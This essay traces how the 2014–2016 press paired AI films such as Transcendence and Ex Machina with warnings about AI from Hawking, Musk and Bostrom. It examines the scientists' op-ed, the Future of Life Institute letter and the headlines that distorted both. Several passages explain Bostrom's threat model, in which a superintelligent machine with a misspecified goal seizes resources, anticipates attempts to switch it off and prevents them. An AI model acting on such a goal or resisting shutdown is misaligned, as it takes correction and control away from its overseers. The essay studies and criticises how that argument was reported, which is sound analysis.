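# How the press used AI films of 2014–2016 to report warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

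## The films, the warnings and the idea of a news peg

Between 2014 and 2016, studios released a series of films about artificial intelligence (AI). In the same years, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned publicly that AI might one day destroy humanity. Journalists often put a film and a warning in the same article and used each to explain or justify the other. This habit, called "pairing" here, appeared in reviews, interviews with directors and long features on the state of the science.

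City AM's *Film review* of *Ex Machina*, a thriller that opened in Britain in January 2015, is a short example. The critic began with "everyone from Stephen Hawking to Elon Musk" warning that "we're about to be slaughtered by artificial super-intelligences", and in the same sentence called the film "a timely reflection" on consciousness and hubris. The rest of the review discusses plot and acting and doesn't mention either man. In their best-known remarks, neither Hawking nor Musk had talked of slaughter or said that the danger was close.

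### Why editors want a peg

A news peg, or hook, is a current event, such as a film's release, that gives an editor a reason to run a story now. In a 2021 newsletter, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) called the peg "a hallowed media principle" and gave the usual defence of it, that news ought to be new and readers may fairly ask why they should care about a subject today. Many outlets require a peg in their instructions for freelancers, according to The Open Notebook's *Why Now?* (2026), a guide for science journalists. In a textbook on feature writing, Ellie Levenson included the hook in a formula with subject, angle and audience.

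The event used as a news peg need not have much to do with the story's subject. The Open Notebook's guide describes how Lauren Schneider, who had written a piece about bats as a student, felt confident enough to pitch it because Halloween was coming. The piece ran in November and didn't mention Halloween. Popular culture can also provide a peg. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, lists a popular culture trend, along with political events, among the things that make a story newsworthy. Poynter (2025), in a glossary of newsroom terms, also counts trends as hooks.

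Some journalists dislike relying on news pegs. Andrew Revkin, who covered the environment for the New York Times, complained of the "tyranny of the news peg", because science moves slowly while news is sudden. The complaint fits AI risk in 2014 fairly well. The argument was about machines that nobody had built and that might be decades away, so on most days editors had no event to connect it to. A film came with a release date, photographs and a director willing to talk. CJR also observed that one strong peg can draw attention to related stories that would otherwise have received little, and a warning several months old is the kind of story that benefits.

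### Three men and their standing

Hawking was a theoretical physicist and probably the most famous living scientist. He had done no research in AI, though he depended on a simple form of it. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. Intel built the newest version of his system with help from the British company SwiftKey, and it learned how he wrote and suggested his next word.

Musk, who ran the electric car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was not an AI researcher either. But he, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had together put $40 million into Vicarious, a company that hoped to build a machine able to think like a person. He told the broadcaster CNBC in June 2014 that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on". In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new group concerned with the risks of technology. WVPE's *Experts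 Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015), a public radio interview with Bostrom, mentioned the pledge.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* gave one reason why a carmaker's opinion should count. People might dismiss such remarks as too much science fiction, it said, but from so prominent an inventor "they carry weight". The article also quoted a Mashable writer who wondered whether Musk had "rare insight" from his position in industry. That is a weak reason to listen to him, because it rests on what he might have seen and not on anything he had shown. Journalists also had a fictional character to compare him to. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, noted that people sometimes likened Musk to Tony Stark, the comic-book inventor who accidentally creates a murderous AI in a film released the following spring.

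Of the three, only Bostrom studied the question for a living. He founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and had been writing since the 1990s about superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. He was highly regarded among philosophers and in Silicon Valley. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought his book important, and that his supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. But *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Week, reported that most full-time AI researchers thought such fears premature. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said the subject "rarely comes up."

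### The lines that the press reused

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came first. Oxford University Press published it on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum's entry on the book, and it reached American shops in September. It became a New York Times bestseller, which the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) treated as a surprise, and Bill Gates recommended it.

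Musk read it within weeks. At the start of August he recommended the book on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The message carries the date 3 August in Pasick's article, while Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) has 2 August; a difference of time zone is the likely explanation. In a follow-up he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

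On 24 October 2014 Musk spoke at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. When an audience member asked about AI, he guessed that it was humanity's "biggest existential threat". An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Then he said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and compared AI's makers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

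In the same answer, Musk said that he was coming round to the idea of regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. Live Science put the existential threat in its headline, and Kedmey (2014) put the demon in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, but neither headline mentioned oversight. The press was still quoting the demon line years later. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, contrasted it with the news that Musk was starting his own AI company, and TechRadar later made it a quote of the day in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*.

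Hawking gave his warning in an interview that the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was asked about his new speech system and replied that a full AI, if people managed to build one, "could spell the end of the human race". In the longer quotation in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), he first called the primitive forms of AI that already existed "very useful", so his warning was specifically about full AI. His reason was that a full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and humans evolve too slowly to compete.

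### The argument in outline

That last remark condenses an idea half a century old. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime code-breaker, pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work also beats them at designing machines. It can design a better machine, which can design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and he favoured building such a machine. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one.

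Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligent system could improve itself by building better hardware and by rewriting its own source code. He thought the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. That would leave little time to notice and correct a mistake.

Bostrom worried that a well-meaning team could specify a machine's original goals badly. A misspecified goal is an objective that a system pursues as written, with results its makers did not want. Bostrom's example, already in the 2003 paper, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Chen's (2014) account, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, the machine starts by collecting paperclips, then improves its own program so that it can get more. With its new abilities it buys paperclips,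 steals them, and perhaps ends by turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory.

In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, Bostrom explained that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have a reason to get rid of humans before they could switch it off, since being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. It could also use the atoms in human bodies to make paperclips. He thought that trying to switch the machine off would not work, because a superintelligent agent would foresee the attempt and take precautions. Loss of control is the general term for a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system.

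A reader called Martin Tornberg objected, underneath the interview, that no superhuman intelligence would have such an unintelligent goal. Much of the dispute is about this point. Bostrom thinks that being good at reaching goals does not make an agent choose sensible ones. A machine would judge any proposal to change its goal by the goal it already had, and by that standard giving up paperclips would be a disaster. In 2003 he found the same reasoning reassuring, because a superintelligence that began with friendly aims would want to keep them. The danger does not depend on a silly goal, either. The Week reported two of his other examples, in which machines told to make humans smile might put electrodes into people's faces, and machines told never to harm humans might prevent any more humans from being born.

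The machine need not hate anyone for this to happen. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the point under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" and dismissed the resentful robot rebellion as "the stuff of science fiction". Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, repeated it for a general audience after the remarks by Musk and Hawking, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He argued that the end of humanity would be a side effect of a machine using all available resources for its task. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, for the premises that human values are very hard to pin down, so an AI's goals may not match them, and that a capable enough system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources whatever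 its task.

The argument is a chain of if-then claims, as Muehlhauser admitted. The technical problems might prove easier than they looked, or the world might cooperate as it did over the ozone layer. He also reported a survey in which leading AI scientists gave an average probability of 8% to an "existential catastrophe" from human-level AI and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance. An 8% chance is high for an outcome that severe, but much lower than the phrase "about to be slaughtered" implies.

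### Films and statements by date

Oxford University Press asked Bostrom whether the future he warned of would be like *The Terminator*. He answered with what he calls good-story bias, the tendency to judge a future likely because it would make a good story. Films need humanlike heroes, a series of obstacles and an enemy with a weakness. A future in which nothing odd happens until everyone is suddenly dead would make a poor film, but he thought something like it far more probable than "a platoon of square-jawed men fighting off a robot army".

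The films of these years had heroes and enemies, though not all had robot armies. In *Transcendence*, a dying AI researcher's mind is uploaded to a computer and grows too powerful for the people who put it there. In *Chappie*, a police robot acquires a mind of its own and grows up among gangsters. In *Ex Machina*, a young programmer's employer wants him to judge whether a robot named Ava is conscious. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, Tony Stark accidentally creates Ultron, an AI that sets out to destroy humanity. *Terminator Genisys* returns to the war between humans and Skynet, the AI of the earlier *Terminator* films. In *Morgan* (2016), a company's risk assessor must decide whether to destroy an artificial person who has turned violent.

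The New Atlantis (2015) counted five such films and a television series between November 2014 and July 2015, more than its writer could remember appearing in any period that short. The table lists them alongside the statements, with American release dates unless marked otherwise.

| Date | Film or series | Statement or event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | *Transcendence* (18 April) | Around this time Hawking and three other scientists publish an op-ed on AI |
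| 3 July 2014 | | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| 2 or 3 August 2014 | | Musk: "more dangerous than nukes" |
| 24 October 2014 | | Musk at MIT: "summoning the demon" |
| 7 November 2014 | *Big Hero 6* | |
| 2 December 2014 | | Hawking on the BBC: "could spell the end of the human race" |
| January 2015 | *Ex Machina* (Britain) | Open letter on AI research; Musk pledges $10 million |
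| 6 March 2015 | *Chappie* | |
| 10 April 2015 | *Ex Machina* | |
| 1 May 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | |
| 28 June 2015 | *Humans* (television) | |
| 1 July 2015 | *Terminator Genisys* | |
| September 2016 | *Morgan* | |

Bostrom's book and all three of the stock quotations were in circulation before any of the 2015 films opened, and none was prompted by a film. The quotations came from a tweet, an answer to a question at an engineering conference and a conversation about speech software. The scientists' op-ed was the exception, as it took *Transcendence* as its starting point. Musk did mention HAL himself, but it was mostly journalists who connected these remarks to the new films, often months later.

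By then reviewers had started to get wrong where and when the quotations were made. Carrie Rickey's *Ex Machina* review for Truthdig, *In ‘Ex Machina,’ a Robo Babe Raises Powerful Questions*, opened with Musk's demon remark and placed it in a "widely reported speech", though he had been answering a question from the audience. TheWrap's *‘Ex Machina’ Review* quoted Hawking's words of December 2014 but dated them "earlier this year".

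## Transcendence and the scientists' op-ed of 2014

In one early case, the scientists themselves linked their warning to a film. Over the weekend when *Transcendence* opened in American cinemas, in April 2014, the Huffington Post published an op-ed on the dangers of advanced AI by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* plays on the film's name in its title. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran almost the same text on 1 May. Within a few days, many outlets were reporting it as a warning from Hawking.

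### The film

Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher. A member of an anti-technology group shoots him with a radioactive bullet. As he is dying, his wife Evelyn uploads his mind to a computer. After she connects him to the internet, he takes over a desert town and makes rapid advances in medicine, energy and the engineering of microscopic particles. He also finds he can use those particles to control people's minds. Evelyn grows afraid of him and agrees to carry a computer virus into his system, which kills them both and shuts down technology across the world. The ending suggests he had meant well.

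Musk appears briefly as himself, in the audience at a conference. Morgan Freeman, who plays a government scientist, joined the governing board of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found.

### The argument, step by step

The op-ed begins with the film. The authors wrote that, with Depp and Freeman on screen with "clashing visions for the future of humanity", it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but they called doing so "potentially our worst mistake ever". They mentioned the film as a reason readers might not believe them, without recommending it or vouching for its accuracy. Giant Freakin Robot's *Stephen Hawking Warns Against Artificial Intelligence* is one of the few reports whose writers noticed this. Its writer understood them to mean that the film might make people less inclined to take AI seriously.

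The op-ed then listed evidence of progress: self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. It called these "merely symptoms of an IT arms race" and said the coming decades would make them look small. It argued that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might do with much more of it, though ending war, disease and poverty would be high on most lists. Creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, the op-ed said, but it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

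The op-ed sorted those risks by how soon they might arrive. In the near term, it warned of weapons that choose their own targets, and noted that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, it predicted that AI would bring "both great wealth and great dislocation" to the economy, and cited Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. A reader could accept both concerns without believing that superintelligence is possible.

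The long-term part of the op-ed rests on two claims. The first, from physics, is that a brain is an arrangement of particles and no physical law prevents other arrangements from computing better. That is a good argument that superhuman machines are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the right arrangement, let alone soon. The second, from Good, is that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. The scientists said that the transition might not go as it does "in the movie", and that Depp's character calls "transcendence" what the writer Vernor Vinge called a "singularity". They imagined such a machine outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing "weapons we cannot even understand". They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at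 all".

The op-ed never explains why a superintelligent machine would harm people. It doesn't mention the argument, which Bostrom had published more than ten years earlier, that a machine could do harm by pursuing a badly specified goal, such as making paperclips. For readers who wondered why a computer would want to manipulate anybody, the nearest answer was in the film, where the computer has a dead man's mind and motives.

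The op-ed imagined an alien civilisation sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades." It asked whether people would reply, "OK, call us when you get here -- we'll leave the lights on", and said this was more or less what was happening with AI. The analogy shows well how little effort was going into something so large. It is much weaker on timing, because the aliens have announced when they are coming and nobody knew when superhuman AI would arrive. The op-ed also left out the possibility that people, who would have to build the AI themselves, could decide not to.

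The scientists' op-ed ended with a call for research that was milder than most of the headlines it produced. It said that little serious work was going on outside four small non-profit institutes, and that everyone should ask what they could do "to improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". It didn't propose a ban, a pause or even a regulator. A short MIT News notice interpreted the op-ed as a request for more money to study the benefits and risks of "the robotic revolution". The op-ed doesn't mention money or a robotic revolution, though more research would need funding.

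The authors also had ties to institutes on their list. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced on 6 May that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Life Institute was even newer. According to The Week, 33 people decided to form it at a meeting in Tegmark's home that April, so it can hardly have done much research by the time the op-ed came out. The biographical notes under the article listed the authors' professorships, prizes and books but did not mention these connections. They don't affect whether the argument is right, but readers might have wanted to know about them.

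### Who wrote it, and what the film added

Joel Achenbach reported in the Washington Post, in an article that The Week reprinted, that Tegmark "put together" the op-ed and lined up the other three. Achenbach called it "a brief, breezy tract". When the op-ed appeared, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström remarked that The Independent made Hawking look like the leader of the group. Häggström said he would bet that Tegmark had started the piece and written it, because it was so close in content and style to an earlier text of Tegmark's.

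Tegmark's earlier essay for the website Edge, *Life As We Know It*, supports the guess. It makes the same argument about particles and physical law, and cites the same 1965 idea of Good's, followed by the same word of Vinge's. Tegmark wrote that whoever controlled the technology would be "out-inventing and out-patenting all human researchers". The op-ed also mentions out-inventing, but leaves out the patents and adds weapons that humans cannot understand. Tegmark also complained in the essay that people were "curiously complacent", and the word "complacency" appears in the op-ed's title.

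The essay doesn't mention *Transcendence*, and its argument is no weaker for that. So the film contributed an opening sentence, two asides, a pun and a publication date in 2014, but none of the reasons for worrying about AI. Several reporters wrongly suggested that the film had prompted the concern. In TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, the writer was unsure whether Hawking had enjoyed the film but thought it "certain the movie got him thinking".

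Russell commented on the film separately. He called some of its technology "a non-starter" but thought its basic premise, superhuman AI, was quite possible. He wanted AI researchers to take seriously the chance that their work might succeed, as nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had done.

The op-ed left out two useful points from Tegmark's essay for Edge. He had written that many experts doubted superhuman AI would come soon, and that people were "nowhere near consensus" on whether it would come in their lifetimes or whether to work for it or against it. He had also proposed that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a lifetime, society should spend at least 1% of GDP on studying it and deciding what to do. This rule of thumb is crude, since the right amount also depends on what the research could achieve, but it gave sceptics a number to dispute, which the op-ed did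 not.

### The Independent's version

The Independent published the second version on 1 May. Its headline attributed to Stephen Hawking the words "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence", followed by a question about whether people were taking AI seriously enough. Those words do not appear in the article itself. The article used the film to explain why people might laugh the subject off, but the headline presents the film as a serious treatment of the subject, apparently with Hawking's approval.

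The changes to the text itself were small.

| Huffington Post, April 2014 | The Independent, 1 May 2014 |
|---|---|
| The film "debuts this weekend" | The film is "playing in cinemas" |
| "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| The aliens send "a text message" | The aliens send "a message" |
| "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| "All of us -- not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

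The second row is the useful one because it helps identify a report's source. A report that quotes "worst mistake in history" must draw on The Independent, directly or indirectly. Most of the reports that give Hawking the most prominence quote it. Achenbach, who credited Tegmark, quoted another sentence as the Huffington Post worded it.

### From four names to one

The Independent gave Hawking the headline and the photograph, though a line under the headline mentioned "a group of leading scientists" and all four authors had a biographical note at the end. The Huffington Post had favoured Hawking less visibly. Its headline named nobody, but the page's web address contained only his name. One blogger who reposted that version in May retitled it *BEWARE OF SUPER MACHINES* (2014) and added Hawking's name, misspelled, to the title.

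Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, was one of the four on the authors' list, and it posted a notice about each version. It named all four scientists in its notice on the Huffington Post article, but in its notice on the later article it mentioned only Hawking, writing that "Stephen Hawking warned" and that "Hawking goes on to say". This is nearly a controlled comparison, since the institute and the argument were the same and mainly the headline had changed, though different staff members may have written the notices. Even people who worked on AI risk for a living, and had every reason to want Russell's name attached to it, left him out of the second notice.

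Several news reports credited the four scientists' op-ed mainly or solely to Hawking. *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern* (Haynes, 2013; the printed year should be 2014), a UPI wire story, named only Hawking in its headline and first sentence and introduced his co-authors in the second paragraph. TechRadar also named all four near the top, but later called them "Hawking and Co." and by the end wrote that Hawking "names four organizations". *Dr Stephen Hawking warns on Artificial Intelligence* (Deccan Chronicle, 2014), a report on The Independent's article, presented Hawking as the only writer. *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (Alex, 2014) called the piece "his op-ed" and joked that Hawking was not afraid of black holes.

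As outlets dropped the scientists' names, they also changed the op-ed's argument. The Deccan Chronicle said the "worst mistake in history" would be to dismiss *the film* as science fiction. The Christian Post did name the four scientists, but its headline made AI itself the possible mistake, when they had meant the failure to take AI seriously. TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) changed the subject to "autonomous robots". Under the headline was a quotation about "what we can do now to avoid the risks", with the half of the sentence about reaping the benefits removed.

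TechRadar's headline put Siri in control of the future, but the op-ed listed Siri among several recent products and treated it as a minor symptom of larger things to come. The article also made two less obvious mistakes. Its writer reported that computers more powerful than the human brain were likely in "the coming decades", but the op-ed used that phrase only to say that today's achievements would probably pale beside later ones. The writer also took comfort that humanity can "learn to avoid the risks", which the op-ed gave as a condition that people had yet to meet.

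Achenbach singled out CNBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking." In December, Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) reported the BBC interview under a nearly identical headline, which suited the interview better than it had suited the spring op-ed. In the interview, Hawking was speaking for himself and did talk of the end of the human race. In the op-ed, four people had written that AI might be the last great event in history unless someone learned to manage it.

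At least one article credited all four scientists. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, written for a trade magazine for engineers, mentioned the others in its headline and listed them in the first paragraph. Its writer also admitted to not having seen the film. Editors elsewhere probably put only Hawking in their headlines because he was the most famous scientist alive, while the word "coauthors" would not attract readers to a textbook writer and two other physicists.

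### What the missing names cost

Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI. On an internet forum whose members had discussed the dangers of AI for years, one commenter called the op-ed "a big deal" and was "startled" to see Russell's name on it, but put little weight on the physicists, who were well outside their field. Informed readers thus ranked the authors in almost the opposite order from the press. Once the coverage no longer mentioned Russell, the usual objection to Hawking, that he was no expert on computers, seemed enough to dismiss the whole op-ed.

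Another member of the forum found the article short of argument and doubted that it would have persuaded anyone who wasn't already worried. Somebody replied that it was an argument from authority, and asked what else one could expect in six paragraphs for a general audience. That is unkind but mostly fair, given the step that the op-ed left out. The reliance on authority also makes the missing names more than a matter of credit. If readers were supposed to believe the claim because of who had signed it, a report that omitted the one signatory with relevant expertise omitted most of the case for it.

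It is unclear how many people noticed the op-ed. Symons, who also called it "Hawking's article", wrote soon afterwards in *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?* that it had received "only modest attention" despite appearing in two major publications. He cited James Hamblin of The Atlantic, who suggested that people don't care much about so abstract a danger when they already have a hundred thousand other concerns, and quoted the line "Do I seriously need to add to that a singularity?" Achenbach, who thought the rise of AI anxiety owed as much to media relations as to technology, wrote instead that CNBC's headline "got everyone's attention".

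Symons and Achenbach could both be right, since Symons was writing about the response to an article and Achenbach about a headline that people could absorb without reading an article. The number of rewritten versions in the first days of May shows that editors thought the story worth publishing, but not that readers understood the argument. The changes the rewriters made to it suggest that many of them hadn't understood it either.

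Even readers who welcomed the op-ed had doubts about where it appeared. One forum member thought it was the cause's biggest endorsement yet, but wished it had a more inclusive list of authors and a more respectable venue than the Huffington Post. Another wasn't sure it was a win to appear alongside celebrity secrets and alarming Easter photographs. Sympathetic readers also changed some of the message. The blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted the long-term argument at length and credited all four authors, but its title referred to the *Terminator* films, which the scientists hadn't mentioned, instead of *Transcendence*.

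### A peg that flopped

The film did badly. According to The Numbers' box-office page, *Transcendence (2014)*, it took $10.9 million in its first American weekend and came fourth. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend and by 72% the weekend after that. It made $23 million in the United States and $103 million worldwide. Its production budget was $100 million, and cinemas keep part of ticket sales, so it lost money. Only 19% of the reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes were favourable.

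When The Independent ran the op-ed on 1 May, *Transcendence* had already earned nearly 88% of its eventual US gross. American cinemas took an average of $83 each from it that day. The op-ed still called it a "Hollywood blockbuster", a phrase left over from the opening weekend, but the same newspaper also published *Johnny Depp's new film Transcendence is yet another expensive flop*, an article on what had gone wrong with the star's career.

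None of this seems to have hurt the op-ed much. A news peg has to be recent and recognisable, and a film starring Depp was both, regardless of ticket sales. His failures were news in themselves. Critics who had no scientist to quote also found the subject timely. BFI's *Transcendence* (2014), the review in the magazine *Sight & Sound*, called the film "a rickety nightmare of the Now" and credited it with "a topical inevitability".

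The film's failure at the box office may have made the op-ed slightly less effective. The scientists had written their two asides for readers who knew the plot, and few did. Saying that an intelligence explosion might go differently from the one "in the movie" doesn't help someone who hasn't seen it. The International Business Times blamed the flop on competition from a Captain America film, but also suggested that audiences might be tired of dystopian films and their warnings. If so, the scientists had tied their own warning to a kind of story that the public was starting to avoid.

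*Transcendence* came out on disc in July and soon dropped out of the news. The press continued to cover Hawking, and in December the Associated Press reported his next warning without mentioning a film.

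## A comparison case without a film: Hawking's BBC interview and the open letter of January 2015

Two events in the winter of 2014–15 provide a rough test of whether the press needed films to report warnings about AI. Hawking gave his BBC interview on 2 December 2014, months after *Transcendence* had opened and failed, and some weeks before *Ex Machina* reached British cinemas. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter about AI research on 11 January 2015. No film prompted either event, so if the press had needed films, both should have drawn less attention, or at least calmer headlines. Newspapers and websites covered both widely, and many journalists brought films into the coverage anyway.

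### Hawking's interview

The interview did have a news hook, Hawking's new speech system, but he was so well known that almost any event would have done. *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), a blog post from ten days later, explained that Hawking's and Musk's names attract attention, and predicted "a media distraction for a day or two". The attention lasted longer than that, and film critics were still quoting Hawking the following spring.

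For balance, the BBC turned to Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, and presented him as less pessimistic. Carpenter thought people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he also expected full AI within a few decades, and he said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than humans would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. He and Hawking differed mainly in which outcome they thought more likely.

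Rory Cellan-Jones, who had interviewed Hawking, followed up with the BBC article *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*. The article opens with a photograph of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*. In the text, Ben Medlock, a co-founder of SwiftKey, welcomes Hawking's remarks but advises readers to take any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". Alex Leveringhaus, a moral philosopher at Oxford, worries about weapons that look for their own targets, and Medlock wonders whether a driverless car should protect the people inside it or those outside. This discussion has little to do with the film. The BBC probably chose the picture because there is no superintelligence to photograph and readers recognise Schwarzenegger.

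AFP's reporters went further and named films in the text. Their round-up of 6 December opens with HAL, the humanoids of *I, Robot* and *The Terminator* before it gets to Hawking. The newest of those films was ten years old, so the reporters were using them to tell readers what sort of story this was, rather than as news pegs.

The rest of AFP's article is better than its opening. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, was pleased that someone from the hard sciences had spoken up. Bostrom said the threat was not immediate but expected machines to overtake people eventually, with "significant existential risks". Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, called Hawking's warning "over the top" and said no data supported it. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime, because machines lacked the common sense people use in messy surroundings.

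Two of the contributions are easy to misread. AFP quoted Stuart Armstrong, whom it called an "Oxford researcher", on the long run of failed predictions that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Alongside the others quoted, he sounds like a sceptic, but he worked at Bostrom's institute and was trying to raise awareness of AI risk, which is compatible with thinking the forecasts worthless. Allan Tucker of Brunel University said that evolution had given people a drive to survive, and that it would be very difficult to build one into a machine. Bostrom's paperclip machine would resist being switched off even without such a drive. AFP didn't quote Bostrom on this point, so readers couldn't know that he and Tucker disagreed about more than the size of the risk.

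The International Business Times reversed the usual pairing by using Hawking's warning as the occasion for an article about films. Its writer predicted that people would ignore Hawking but "drop everything to watch a good movie", and so recommended seven films or series "equally as foreboding". One was *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, which would not open for another five months. Another was *Blade Runner*, whose androids, as the writer pointed out, are only fighting for their own freedom. In *Tron: Legacy*, the conflict begins with a dispute over who invented some video games. None of the seven summaries includes a machine that redesigns itself, which was what worried Hawking. The list showed that many films have dangerous machines in them, but it gave readers no evidence for or against Hawking's view.

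### A letter about research

A month later the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no reporters and forbade anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission, so that people would talk candidly. They held one session each on the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Bostrom, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, all spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, which had "science or fiction" in its title. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, found it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk spoke at such a meeting, "long the domain of obscure academics".

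The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dull and mostly about progress in speech recognition, translation and similar tasks. The signatories think the benefits could be huge, and mention ending disease and poverty. They recommend "expanded research" to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Their strongest warning is that they want to avoid "potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "robot", though the institute attached a longer list of research topics that had a section on superintelligence.

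CNET's story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), begins with the news that people are decades away from building "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". *And just how do you stop every government or scientist from doing* (2015), a blog repost of the story, includes a photo caption that probably came from CNET. It describes an ape-like walking robot that might one day be useful on the moon, "or it could be a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction", which was presumably a joke.

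The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, is less colourful than CNET's but more misleading. CNET's editors exaggerated what the signatories wanted, while the BBC's stated the opposite, since the signatories had asked for more research and had not pledged to rein in anything. The BBC story is a fair summary until it turns to "rampant AI", where the writer reused Hawking's remarks from December and the video.

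Colm Gorey's article in Silicon Republic, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015), presented the letter as a deal. It used a picture of a Terminator and reported that the group wanted more regulation, which the letter never mentions. Gorey admitted that the institute had not put things "in such dramatic terms".

Other editors avoided this and ran accurate headlines, such as The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers of artificial intelligence* and *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). All these journalists had the same short text, and none had a new film to promote. The alarming versions therefore came from editorial habit, which didn't depend on a film release.

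Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot". He invited readers to look at the letter and wonder how, within a day, the media could describe it as "apocalyptic" and a warning of a "robot uprising". He had a point about the letter, but his institute had also recruited the two signatories most likely to produce such coverage, and it seems not to have minded all of the results. The announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists thirteen outlets as sample coverage, including the BBC and CNET, and doesn't criticize any of them.

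### Sofge's attack on the coverage

The most thorough criticism came from the journalist Erik Sofge, who published *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* in Popular Science on 15 January 2015. He called the institute's letter "remarkably even-handed" and the BBC's headline a "falsehood".

Sofge accused reporters of routinely reading a document online, interviewing nobody who had worked on it, and pasting in old remarks by Musk and Hawking instead. He said the remarks looked like context but came from two men talking about "a subject that is neither of their specialties". In his account, the reporters then added a headline that made readers think of skeletal androids. He blamed this partly on haste. He also suspected that reporters avoided experts as a tactic, perhaps unconsciously, because experts tend to explain that there is no emergency, which ruins the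 story.

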